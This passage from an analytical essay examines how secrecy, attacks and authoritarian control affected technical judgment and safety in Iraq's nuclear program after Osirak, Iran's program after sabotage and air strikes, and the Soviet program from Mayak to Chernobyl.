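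Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. German engineers brought secret designs to Baghdad in 1988, and his group's centrifuge work advanced quickly. PC-3 told inspectors that it had avoided foreign help for fear of exposure, for example through foreign sting operations. Its separators performed poorly to the end. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups used different technologies, but it fits Kantrowitz's view that a closed group is slow to find its own mistakes. It also shows that a more powerful and more brutal manager could open a secret program to outsiders when the civilian scientists had not.

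### How much the program grew

Reiter writes that after the raid the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures, which he takes from Hamza and from Jafar's memoir, suggest a huge and angry response, but they should be read with caution.

The Survey Group reports that the covert office started with several hundred staff and that the whole program had several thousand personnel in early 1991. Reiter's total of 7,000 is compatible with this if it includes technicians and other staff. Albright quotes the CIA as telling Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 "nuclear scientists and technicians", so calling them all scientists overstates the number of scientists. The cost is even less certain. Albright puts the enrichment work at more than $1 billion, while the FAS summary puts the electromagnetic plants alone at $4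 billion to $8 billion.

Hamza's reliability is disputed. After defecting in 1995, Kamel called him a professional liar. Khadduri and Ritter said that most of his work had not been on weapons, and Albright, who had once written an article with him, came to think that he exaggerated his experiences. Others, including the former CIA director James Woolsey, defended him. Hamza's own statements have also changed. In 1998 he claimed that Iraq had expected to evade inspections at Osirak, but in 2003 he conceded that cheating with that reactor would have been difficult.

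Looking only at the program's total growth also obscures when it happened. The Survey Group found that Iraq studied enrichment methods for most of the 1980s and took serious steps toward building a nuclear infrastructure only near the last year of the war with Iran. The main expansion therefore came long after the raid, during the same years as Kamel's rise.

Scholars still disagree about how the raid affected Iraq's chances of getting a bomb. Reiter thinks it caused no substantial delay and may even have sped up the work. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path. Arms Control Wonk (2005) reviewed Reiter's sources and found that the Iraqi scientists all agreed Osirak had not been part of a secret weapons program. Jafar told inspectors that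 Iraq could not have carried out the enrichment program without the attack.

The date of Barzan's request to Jafar matters more for explaining the secrecy than the length of any delay. If Saddam already wanted a bomb by June 1980, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have forced Iraq to hide at least part of the work even without the raid. The raid made the hiding more urgent and much more thorough, and it removed the French technicians, but it does not explain all of the secrecy.

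### Bad news and its route to Saddam

People inside the program complained freely enough. Braut-Hegghammer describes endless meetings in which scientists blamed one another for delays, and much shouting in 1987 when they realised they would miss their deadline. She adds that no one was willing to tell Saddam. He knew nothing about nuclear science and heard only what the scientists chose to pass on.

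PC-3's monthly progress reports for 1989 and 1990, which inspectors seized after the war, list short circuits and unreliable components. Albright used the reports to work out how badly the separators performed. In November 1990, the best month, the eight machines at Tarmiya produced about 5 percent of what they were designed to produce. Although the engineers had recorded these faults, Iraq told inspectors that it had never revised the installation schedule, under which the plant should have had 24 machines by January 1991.

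The staff at Tuwaitha may also have produced results for show. In 1989 they adjusted one small separator to enrich uranium to a higher level, though this meant it produced very little, 7.3 grams in total. Hamza said this was a trick to quiet growing criticism of Jafar. Albright found the claim consistent with the production records, which show a sudden burst of this material and none afterward.

Khadduri made a more serious charge, calling a 1990 report to Saddam a "blatant exaggeration". He found the report in 1991 while copying Jafar's top-secret papers onto an optical disc. He told the Associated Press (2003) that its clever wording could have convinced a reader that Iraq had made a couple of kilograms of enriched uranium, when it had made a couple of grams. A bomb would have needed about 18 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

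Khadduri wrote his memoir to argue that Washington had exaggerated Iraq's nuclear threat, but his account is still plausible. According to the Iraqi figures in Albright, the separators had made about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium by the end of 1990, but nearly all of it was far below the enrichment needed for a bomb. A report to Saddam could have misled him without stating anything false, by leaving out the level of enrichment. It is also significant that a senior scientist learned only by chance what the president had been told.

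Fear explains part of this silence. Jafar had gone to prison for writing to Saddam about a colleague, and he is unlikely to have forgotten it. The program's scientists were also exempt from military service during a war that killed hundreds of thousands, which gave them another reason to keep their jobs. Kamel was notorious for brutality toward his employees and threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delay. A physicist who wanted to stop work over a hazard would have had to consider that Kamel might see the request as deliberate delay.

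Yet Kamel never carried out the threat, and Braut-Hegghammer blames weak institutions more than terror. She argues that dictators such as Saddam weaken the state so that no rival can use it, which leaves them without officials who can plan or check a complicated project. Her other case is Libya, where scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s with no results and often did not come to work. Nobody had bombed Libya's nuclear sites, so if the failures there were similar, an attack is not necessary to produce them.

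Secrecy made matters worse in Iraq because no outsider knew enough to tell Saddam the truth about the program. Foreign engineers knew only about the pieces they had sold, and the IAEA could not assess plants it did not know about.

### The crash program of 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations imposed an embargo. In mid-August the leadership ordered a crash program to build one bomb. Iraq's plants could not supply the uranium, so it planned to take highly enriched reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards at Tuwaitha. It intended to extract the uranium, enrich some of it further in fifty centrifuges it had yet to build, and finish a weapon within six months.

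Albright writes that by mid-January 1991 the work was several months behind and that Iraq was unlikely to have had an explosive device before that summer or the end of the year. The Iraqi scientists estimated that they could not have assembled one before the end of 1992. Braut-Hegghammer reports that Kamel had told Saddam in autumn 1990 that they were on the threshold of success.

The haste also affected the bomb design. On 12 January 1991, days before the bombing began, the designers fixed the size of one of the main explosive components. Iraq later said that it chose the size mainly to fit the available missile, and that it had no program of experiments to test the design options its computers had produced. Iraq had an interest in playing down its progress, so the designers may have done more than it admitted. Either way, little time remained to look for dangerous mistakes.

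The 1981 raid was only a remote cause of the rush in Iraq's 1990 crash program. The deadline came from Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait and the embargo that followed. The program is therefore better evidence of how haste affects technical judgment than of what follows an attack.

The plan could easily have hurt people. It included quickly dissolving irradiated reactor fuel, which is intensely radioactive, at a site that enemy aircraft were likely to bomb. Allied bombers destroyed the equipment at Tuwaitha before the extraction could start.

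### Accidents and the safety of the bomb

There is little evidence that the move into secrecy caused accidents. Albright describes frequent breakdowns in the separators, which reduced output, but there is no sign that they injured anyone. Good injury records would be hard to find, however, because the program's managers hid documents and dismantled laboratories in 1991. The plants had also barely started to run, and Iraq had so little enriched uranium that there were few chances for the worst kinds of nuclear accident.

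The engineers did consider some hazards. At Rashdiya, the secret site that answered directly to Kamel, they tested centrifuges in pits surrounded by concrete walls forty centimetres thick, which they had calculated was necessary in case a heavy casing broke loose at high speed. Iraq also planned to reuse Osirak's designs for radiation protection in a secret replacement reactor, which it abandoned in 1988. Staff thought about accidents in places that no outsider could visit, where a failed test would also have destroyed equipment that was hard to replace. Neither example shows that anyone at these sites could have stopped work over a danger.

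The most worrying judgment came from a UN inspector, cited by Sagan, who said that the Iraqi bomb design packed in so much uranium that he would not want to be nearby if the device fell off a desk. This was one inspector's opinion of a weapon that existed only on paper. In April 1992 the IAEA asked weapon designers from the United States, Britain, France and Russia to review the captured documents, and they reportedly concluded that bottlenecks could have delayed a working bomb by at least three years. They were asked how far Iraq had got, not whether its bomb would have been safe to handle.

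Iraq said it had not settled the weapon's internal design when the bombing stopped the work. Its designers might have corrected the fault, as South Africa's engineers recognised the shortcomings of their first device. But the team was rushed, had no testing program, and worked for a minister who had told Saddam that the bomb was nearly ready, so it would have been hard for them to ask for the delay.

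## Iran: inspectors, regulators and spy hunts after sabotage and air strikes

Malware, assassinations, sabotage and air strikes have hit Iran's nuclear program since about 2010. In that time Iran has shut IAEA inspectors out of nearly all its nuclear sites. It has also given the job of protecting those sites to the Revolutionary Guards, a military force that answers to the supreme leader rather than the elected government.

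The attacks explain much of inspectors' loss of access since June 2025, but less of the earlier losses, because Iran hid nuclear work before the sabotage began and has also cut inspections in disputes over sanctions. Iran's nuclear regulator is part of the organisation it regulates, which is a separate and older weakness in accident safety.

### The attacks

The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, around 2010, and assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists over the next two years. In 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge hall at Natanz, and gunmen killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's past weapons work. In 2021 another explosion hit Natanz, and a centrifuge workshop in Karaj was apparently sabotaged. Israel bombed several nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three on 22 June. The two countries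 attacked again on 28 February 2026. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran then reported attacks on the Natanz and Bushehr sites and on a heavy water plant at Khondab.

### Secrecy before the air strikes

IAEA inspectors have found uranium at four places that Iran never declared as nuclear sites. According to Davenport's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (2021), the agency dates the material and activities at three of them to 2003, when it believes Iran had an organised weapons program. That was years before Stuxnet, but after Iraq bombed the unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s. Khadduri, the Iraqi scientist, told the BBC in 2006 that Iran had benefited from Iraq's experience and was better prepared for "deep covertness", as Ynet reported. This is weak evidence because he had never worked in the Iranian program.

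In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. It also ended its practice of telling the IAEA about new facilities as soon as it decided to build them, and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Parliament had demanded restrictions of this kind in a law passed days after Fakhrizadeh was killed, but the law's declared purpose was to make the United States lift sanctions. The killing probably helped the law pass without being the reason for it.

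Iran later withdrew its approval of several individual inspectors. In June 2024, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, was still asking Iran to take them back, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants, so the headline overstates the loss of access. When the bombing began in June 2025, the IAEA had verified all but 8 kilograms of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, which totaled roughly 441 kilograms.

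### The cameras at Karaj

The clearest early link between an attack and lost access is at the Karaj workshop, which makes centrifuge parts. Inspectors could no longer enter it after February 2021, but four IAEA cameras kept recording under a special arrangement. The sabotage in June destroyed one camera. Iran removed the other three and turned inspectors away once in September and twice in October. Davenport writes that officials told *The Wall Street Journal* the workshop had meanwhile made parts for about 170 centrifuges.

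Iran told the IAEA that its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea and offered to let Iran examine them in front of IAEA staff. According to Israel Hayom (2021), the Iranian outlet Nournews answered that nobody would service or replace the cameras until "the responsible bodies" had finished their security and technical checks.

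The two sides settled the dispute that December. Under the terms the IAEA (2021) published, the agency would give Iran's security and judiciary officials a sample camera to analyse with inspectors present, and then install new cameras. Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that when Iran finally let the IAEA see the damaged equipment, one camera's data storage unit was missing. Its absence remained unexplained.

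As in the proposed chain of events, the sabotage gave security officials a say over the IAEA's cameras, and the inspectors lost about half a year of footage. The agreement also showed how monitoring could be restored, since the IAEA gave up very little by letting suspicious officers take a camera apart.

### After the June 2025 strikes

The bombing itself caused the first loss of access in 2025. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their own safety. Grossi told the UN Security Council that Iran had agreed to let inspectors visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the attacks prevented the visit, as Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية* reported. Iran has refused every request since, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is.

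On 25 June, Iran's parliament voted to formally suspend cooperation with the IAEA, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law a week later, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). Mohammad Eslami, who heads the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), later said that the Supreme National Security Council judges whether any cooperation with inspectors complies with the law. The Council, where senior ministers sit with military commanders, relies on reports from the AEOI, according to Eghtesad Online's *Interaction with IAEA in Conformity with Iran’s Parliamentary Law* (2025). The Council had shaped nuclear policy for years, so the law may have changed its formal role more than its actual power.

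Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to inspect all declared sites, including the bombed ones. By November the IAEA had carried out about a dozen inspections, but none at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, according to TRT World's *IAEA*. Newsday reported that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant still under construction.

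Under the same law, Iran opened undamaged sites and kept bombed ones closed, which is the best evidence that the strikes themselves affected access. But the bombed sites were also the most sensitive, since they had held most of the enriched uranium. Iran would have had reasons to hide that material or bargain with it even if the sites had not been bombed.

The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. On 20 November the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states, demanded a full account of Iran's uranium and centrifuges. That same day, Iran declared the agreement terminated. In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks and continuing threats, and said they would conflict with its essential security.

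### The 2026 war and the failed memorandum

The attacks of 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. Iran did not let inspectors back in until 1–3 June, when they visited Bushehr. On 17 June Pezeshkian and President Donald Trump signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Grossi said a week later that inspections were "going to happen". Iran's foreign ministry had just denied that any were scheduled at the bombed sites, according to WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*.

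Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Most of the record for the rest of the year comes from an IAEA report of 13 November, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. Iran did not let inspectors into the Tehran Research Reactor or the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, although the June 2025 strikes had damaged neither. On 9 September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Inspectors returned only to Bushehr, in September and October.

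The pattern of early 2026 therefore no longer held. Undamaged laboratories were now closed, while Bushehr was open even though attackers had hit its grounds that spring. Damage alone can't explain this, and bargaining probably explains more.

Grossi told reporters on 18 November that Tehran now tied the inspectors' return to a wider political deal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. He said the IAEA could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it. Days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had ruled out access until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, including the lifting of sanctions. Grossi still wanted small technical steps that did not have to wait for a treaty, but as of mid-November the two sides had not agreed on them.

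### Does inspection help an attacker?

Iran has made three different complaints about the IAEA. In 2021 it suspected that the agency's cameras had helped the saboteurs. After June 2025 its officials complained that the agency's Board had given Israel a pretext by finding Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the bombing began. In November 2026 Gharibabadi said that the IAEA probably wanted to see the damaged plants to measure how well American weapons had worked.

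The suspicion about the cameras is the weakest of these, since Iran claimed only to be investigating it. The complaint about a pretext is political and would not justify removing a camera. Gharibabadi's charge about motive is also unsupported, but inspections could still reveal useful information to the attackers. An inspector who walks through a bombed enrichment hall learns what survived, and the IAEA reports its findings to a board that includes the United States. The agency's June 2026 report also described regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The IAEA had seen the traffic in commercial satellite images, which the attackers could also buy, but inspectors on the ground could learn far more.

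Grossi replies that inspections can take Iran's security into account but that Iran cannot suspend them. He has repeatedly offered to discuss how inspectors would enter the damaged sites, and presents the Cairo agreement as proof that the two sides can manage the risk. Iran has not said publicly which findings it would want to keep out of the IAEA's reports, so it is hard to judge whether narrower inspections would satisfy it.

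### The Revolutionary Guards and SPND

The Guards' formal role in nuclear security grew after the sabotage of 2020 and 2021. In early 2022 the head of Iran's civil defence body announced a new nuclear command, according to Shafaq News' *IRGC forms a new nuclear command center* (2022). Kleiman (2022) wrote that the command would answer to the Guards' intelligence branch and protect scientists as well as buildings. In March 2022, state media credited it with foiling an Israeli plot at the Fordow enrichment plant, according to Iran Watch (2022). The account of the plot came entirely from Iranian officials, who had an interest in showing that the command was useful.

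Rivalry between the Guards and the Intelligence Ministry may also have played a part. Atalayar's *Nuclear Corps Command is a step towards further secrecy*, an opinion article hostile to the government, argues that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, used the command to end their long conflict. If so, the Guards gained from sabotage somewhat as Himmler gained from the raid on Peenemünde. But their known role is narrower than the SS's. The command guards the sites, while the AEOI, a civilian body, still runs them. There is no public sign that Guards officers set deadlines or choose designs there, as Kamel's ministry could in Iraq.

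Research with possible military uses has been under military control for longer. Fakhrizadeh led the defence ministry's Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known as SPND. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that Albright heads, describes SPND as a network of subordinate groups and front companies that has done research and purchasing related to nuclear weapons. Such a network can also draw on veterans of the old weapons program who now work at universities and private firms. Iran denies that it has ever sought a bomb.

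Parliament gave SPND a legal basis in April 2024, fourteen months before the air strikes, so the strikes did not create the military side of the program or scatter it among many organisations. They may have made it more important, since the declared plants are now in ruins, but outsiders can't check this. IAEA inspectors normally go where a state declares nuclear material, and without the Additional Protocol they have little means of examining a laboratory that Iran has not declared. No outsider would review a dangerous experiment in such a laboratory.

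### Spy cases

Mehdi Farid's case shows how much harsher the courts became after the June 2025 strikes. Police arrested him in May 2023, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for spying. In July 2025 a new trial ended in a death sentence, and Iran hanged him on 22 April 2026. Two human rights groups outside Iran said he had worked for the AEOI, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran executes former nuclear employee on spying charges* (2026). But the judiciary called him a manager at the civil defence body, which denied that he had held any post there.

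Farid was in custody throughout the war, so new conduct on his part can't explain why his second sentence was harsher. The prosecutor had appealed against the first sentence, possibly before the war, and a harsher one might have followed anyway. Still, the timing suggests that the strikes led Iran to treat suspects more harshly.

The hunt for spies went far beyond nuclear staff. Iranian authorities said they had detained more than 700 people on suspicion of spying or collaborating after the June 2025 war, according to i24NEWS's *Iran executes a man after being accused by the Supreme Court*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Executes Two Men Convicted of Spying for Israel* (2026) reported that the hangings became more frequent after February 2026. Rights groups say the trials are often opaque, which makes it impossible to tell how many of the accused were spies, though some probably were. The United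 States has offered $20 million for information about the nuclear program, so Iran's security officers have good reason to expect more spies.

None of the charges against Farid concerned a safety complaint, so his case does not show what happens to an engineer who reports a cracked pipe. But it makes asking a foreign colleague about a fault riskier.

A bill before parliament in September 2026 would restrict contact with foreign academic institutions and could make such contact a crime. The government objected to it. Majid Ansari, the vice president for legal affairs, warned that researchers would emigrate if the law treated every foreign contact as criminal, according to Iran International. Senior officials could evidently still oppose a security measure in public, even in a dictatorship during a war scare, but a junior engineer might not have been able to.

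### The safety regulator

The Iran Nuclear Regulatory Authority (INRA) is responsible for reactor safety in Iran, and it licenses and inspects the Bushehr power plant. Under a 1974 law, the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) both builds and regulates nuclear plants. The AEOI set up INRA as its regulatory department, and the AEOI's head nominates INRA's president.

Eight senior regulators from seven countries reviewed this arrangement in early 2010, at Iran's invitation. In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission to the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2010), they found INRA "de facto independent" but saw a potential conflict of interest in its position. They thought it regulated Bushehr effectively and had dedicated staff, but too few of them. INRA's project budget passed through the AEOI's plan, and INRA had little trouble getting the money because the AEOI's chairman supported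 it. A less supportive chairman could presumably have made the money harder to get.

The reviewers urged Iran to pass a law that INRA had drafted several years earlier to make itself independent. They also asked Iran to join the Convention on Nuclear Safety and a companion treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste, whose members review one another's safety records. INRA still belonged to the AEOI in 2018, according to Iran Watch's *European Officials Meet with the Head of AEOI's National Regulatory Authority* (2018). Its head, Mohammad Reza Kardan, has also sounded more like a promoter than a regulator, telling Nuclear Engineering International that "we are aiming for" 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2040.

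On paper, then, INRA does not meet the definition of independent safety staff, because of a law older than the Islamic Republic. The sabotage does not seem to have cut it off from foreign help either. A European project to strengthen INRA, with regulators from Slovenia, Hungary and Czechia among the partners, began in April 2017 and finished its first phase by April 2022, according to Iran Watch's *The European Union completes the first phase of co-operation* (2022). During those years saboteurs hit Natanz and Karaj, and Iran removed the IAEA's cameras. Iran evidently could treat foreign safety experts differently from safeguards inspectors.

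Iran continued to share some safety information even during the 2026 war. It is a party to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges states to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders. No such accident occurred at Bushehr, but Iran repeatedly told the IAEA about attacks on the site. One destroyed a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. UN News (2026) reported that in another, a projectile fragment killed a member of the plant's protection staff, but radiation levels did not rise. Grossi pointed out that even auxiliary buildings at a power plant may hold vital safety equipment.

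Iran had little to lose by sharing news of a near miss at Bushehr, a working reactor, because it embarrasses the attackers and alarms the neighbours. An account of what remains in the Isfahan tunnels, by contrast, could help the attackers target another strike. Bushehr also differs from the enrichment plants because Russia built it and INRA drew on Russian help to regulate it.

Nobody outside Iran can check the hazards at the bombed plants. Workers clearing the sites may be exposed to uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, which forms a highly toxic gas on contact with moist air. The Cairo agreement had covered the safety of the damaged sites and the risk of contamination, but only to protect visiting inspectors. INRA is the only known reviewer of the workers' safety, and the 2010 mission examined only INRA's work on power plants.

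## The Soviet nuclear program, 1945–1986: secrecy without an attack

The Soviet Union built its first nuclear weapons at hidden sites, split up knowledge of the work and put the head of the secret police in charge. Germany and Iraq took some of the same steps after air raids, but no enemy bombed the Soviet program. The comparison is imperfect because Soviet leaders had just survived a German invasion and feared an American nuclear attack.

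Safety was still often terrible. The plutonium plant at Mayak, in the southern Urals, exposed thousands of workers to very high radiation doses and poured waste into a river that villagers drank from. In 1986 the operators at Chernobyl did not know that their emergency shutdown system could make the reactor's power surge. Yet insiders had measured the Mayak workers' doses from the start and had found the shutdown fault more than two years before the accident. Secrecy hid these dangers more from the public and the operators than from the people in charge.

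### From Beria to an industrial ministry

In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made Lavrentiy Beria chairman of a special committee to build the bomb. Beria gave up formal leadership of the secret police within months but kept running the committee, and he could still use informers and camp prisoners. Neither Himmler nor Kamel had such complete control over a program's staff, information and management.

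Workers lived in closed cities, which did not appear on maps and which outsiders needed a permit to enter. Mayak's employees and their families lived 5 to 10 kilometres from the plant in what is now Ozyorsk, a city that for a long time had only a code name and a number. An engineer who worried about the plant had no local newspaper, independent doctor or outside colleague to turn to.

Objecting to Beria was risky but not always fatal. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of the committee, wrote to Stalin in autumn 1945 that Beria did not understand the science and treated scientists with contempt. Stalin let him leave the project. The next year Kapitsa lost the institute he directed and then spent years working at his country house. Like Jafar in Iraq, he complained about the treatment of scientists, not about a hazard.

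Beria's rivals arrested him in June 1953, after Stalin's death, and the program passed to a new industrial ministry, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. Efim Slavsky, a metallurgical engineer, ran it from 1957 until November 1986. Dissent became less dangerous, at least for the famous, and the ministry tolerated some objections from insiders as long as they did not make them public. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged Nikita Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues and went ahead with the tests, but Sakharov kept his post. He lost access to secret work only in 1968, after an essay of his appeared abroad.

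### Worker doses at Mayak

Mayak began operating in 1948. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, its workers received an average external dose of about 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953. That is roughly ten times the annual average that most countries now allow. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* reports that the average reached 0.3 sieverts in 1951, about fifteen times today's limit, and that 17 percent of the workers accumulated more than 1 sievert in total from gamma rays. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* identified 43 workers with acute radiation sickness.

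*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the exposures to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. This is plausible for plutonium dust, since workers had no respirators in the years of heaviest intake, 1949 to 1958, and routine monitoring of plutonium in the body came only later. It doesn't explain the gamma doses. Workers wore film badges from the start, according to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers*, so the plant had measurements of their doses and kept them working.

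Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation either. Mayak's workers received substantially larger radiation doses than workers at Hanford, the American plutonium plant, which was also secret and built in a hurry. Doses at Mayak fell sharply during the 1950s, while the plant and its city remained closed to outsiders. Beria's departure may have helped, but so may have better equipment, more experience and less urgency once the Soviet Union had a stock of bombs.

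### The Techa river and the 1957 explosion

Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak discharged more than 100 petabecquerels of radioactive waste through settling ponds into the Techa river. A petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second. About 98 percent of the waste entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. About 30,000 people lived along the banks. Those far downstream took in radioactive strontium and caesium mainly through drinking water and food, according to *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation*.

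The main discharges came after the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, so the race to that test does not explain them. The plant was still expanding output, and proper storage would have taken time and money. In 1951 the plant began sending waste to Lake Karachay instead, so someone in the program had evidently recognised the danger to the river while Beria was still in charge. But in 1967 the wind spread radioactive dust from the lake's dried-out bed.

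On 29 September 1957 a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded at Mayak after its cooling system failed and the waste heated up and dried out. The explosion released about 740 petabecquerels, of which roughly a tenth drifted away from the site. The authorities began evacuating villagers about a week later, without telling them why they had to leave, and eventually moved 10,000 to 12,000 people.

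Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, but the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed his account. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989, and detailed information about Mayak's releases became available only in the early 1990s.

Secrecy most clearly harmed the villagers, who had no reason to avoid contaminated water or food if nobody warned them. It did not cause the cooling system to fail. The program may have had a real secret to protect, since the quantity and composition of the waste could have helped American analysts estimate Soviet plutonium output. But a warning not to drink from the river would have revealed far less than the discharge figures.

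### A reactor with two faults

The same ministry developed the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, gives the fullest account of how the reactor's faults went uncorrected. It includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, who had worked at Chernobyl and may have been inclined to defend its operators. The IAEA's advisers accepted most of the commission's criticism of the design but judged the operators more harshly than the commission did.

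Water cools an RBMK and also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, while blocks of graphite slow the neutrons down. When the water boils into steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons. Under some conditions the reaction then speeds up, which produces more heat and more steam. The designers had calculated that the reactor would shut itself down if it lost all its cooling water. Later calculations, beginning in 1980, showed that its power would instead rise uncontrollably.

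The control rods, which operators insert to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, had a separate fault. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods, and when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. Full insertion took 18 seconds, so if many rods started from the top, an emergency shutdown could begin by raising the power.

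Russian Life (2016) quotes the historian David Marples as writing that several people at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, expressed concern in the early 1970s. They reportedly found more than thirty design flaws, and at least one official lost his job for pointing them out. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that people could still lose their jobs for raising design faults twenty years after Beria.

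### The accident at Leningrad in 1975

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke in the first RBMK, at the Leningrad plant, and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. Shteynberg's commission found this unconvincing, because a group the ministry set up after the accident had asked for urgent work on how the reactor behaved when steam built up. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but the ministry did not install one before 1986.

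Yusov (2024), in *Аварія на Ленінградській АЕС (1975) у контексті передумов Чорнобиля*, gives a key role to the engineer at the controls, Mikhail Karrask. Operator error and bad design may both have contributed. The staff at Leningrad had too few control rods in the core before the accident, as did the staff at Chernobyl eleven years later.

Drawing on its early experience, the program decided in 1976 to use more highly enriched fuel and add local automatic controls to make the reactors more stable. But the IAEA found that Chernobyl's operating staff never learned the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, and blamed poor communication between the organisations running the plants. *The Soviet Union’s pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* quotes a book passage that goes further, saying that officials treated reactor accidents as state secrets and kept them even from the industry's managers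 and operators. An engineer at Chernobyl would have had trouble telling official secrecy from rivalry between bureaucracies.

### The warning from Ignalina

In late 1983, engineers starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, measured the rod effect. Engineers at Chernobyl also found it while starting up Unit 4, the reactor that exploded in 1986.

The Kurchatov Institute wrote on 23 December 1983 that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The letter appears to have prompted proposals to redesign the rods, study how the reactor behaved in accidents and, in the meantime, limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. Shteynberg's commission thought these measures might have prevented the disaster.

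The reactor's design institute followed with a letter on 2 February 1984, proposing that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. Forgotten Chernobyl, a website that published a translation, credits the letter to Ignalina's operators and lists Chernobyl among the recipients, whose addresses were disguised as post-box numbers.

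So the finding was not entirely withheld from Chernobyl. Somebody there could presumably have read the letter, although secrecy may have kept it from circulating widely. But nobody put the limit into the operating instructions or explained the danger to the control-room staff. The proposed limit would not have been enough anyway, since it still allowed a dangerously small reserve of rods in the core. Many specialists apparently thought the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

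Security officers could collect safety warnings as well as suppress them. On 20 May 1983, Samoylov (1983), a KGB lieutenant colonel in Moscow, reported that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants were the most dangerous to keep using because fitting a protective shell around an RBMK was practically impossible. A reader underlined the passage. The warning concerned containment, not control rods, and there is no sign that it led to any repairs.

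### What the operators did not know

On 25 April 1986 Chernobyl's staff began reducing power at Unit 4 for a test of its backup electricity supply. At two in the afternoon the Kiev grid controller asked them to wait, and they did not resume until after eleven that night. The power then fell almost to zero. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the operators withdrew more control rods to compensate. They stabilised the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat, although the test plan called for at least 700.

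The operators were required to shut down the reactor if the reserve of rods in the core fell to the equivalent of 15. Later calculations put it at eight just before the test. The control room had no direct display of this number, and the computer took several minutes to calculate it. The instructions treated the reserve mainly as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core. They did not warn that an emergency shutdown with too few rods inserted could accelerate the reaction.

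At 1:23:40 an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within seconds the power surged and the reactor exploded. The IAEA thought the descending control rods had probably been the decisive factor, though it was not certain what started the surge.

The operators were still partly responsible, because they had run the reactor below the required reserve for hours on 25 April and changed the test on the spot when it did not go to plan. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised it, went to prison. But some of the original accusations were wrong. Soviet experts had said that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. Disconnecting the emergency cooling system was part of the approved test, and an account in Nuclear Engineering International points out that the safety documents of the time let the chief engineer authorise it.

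### Volkov's letters and the official version

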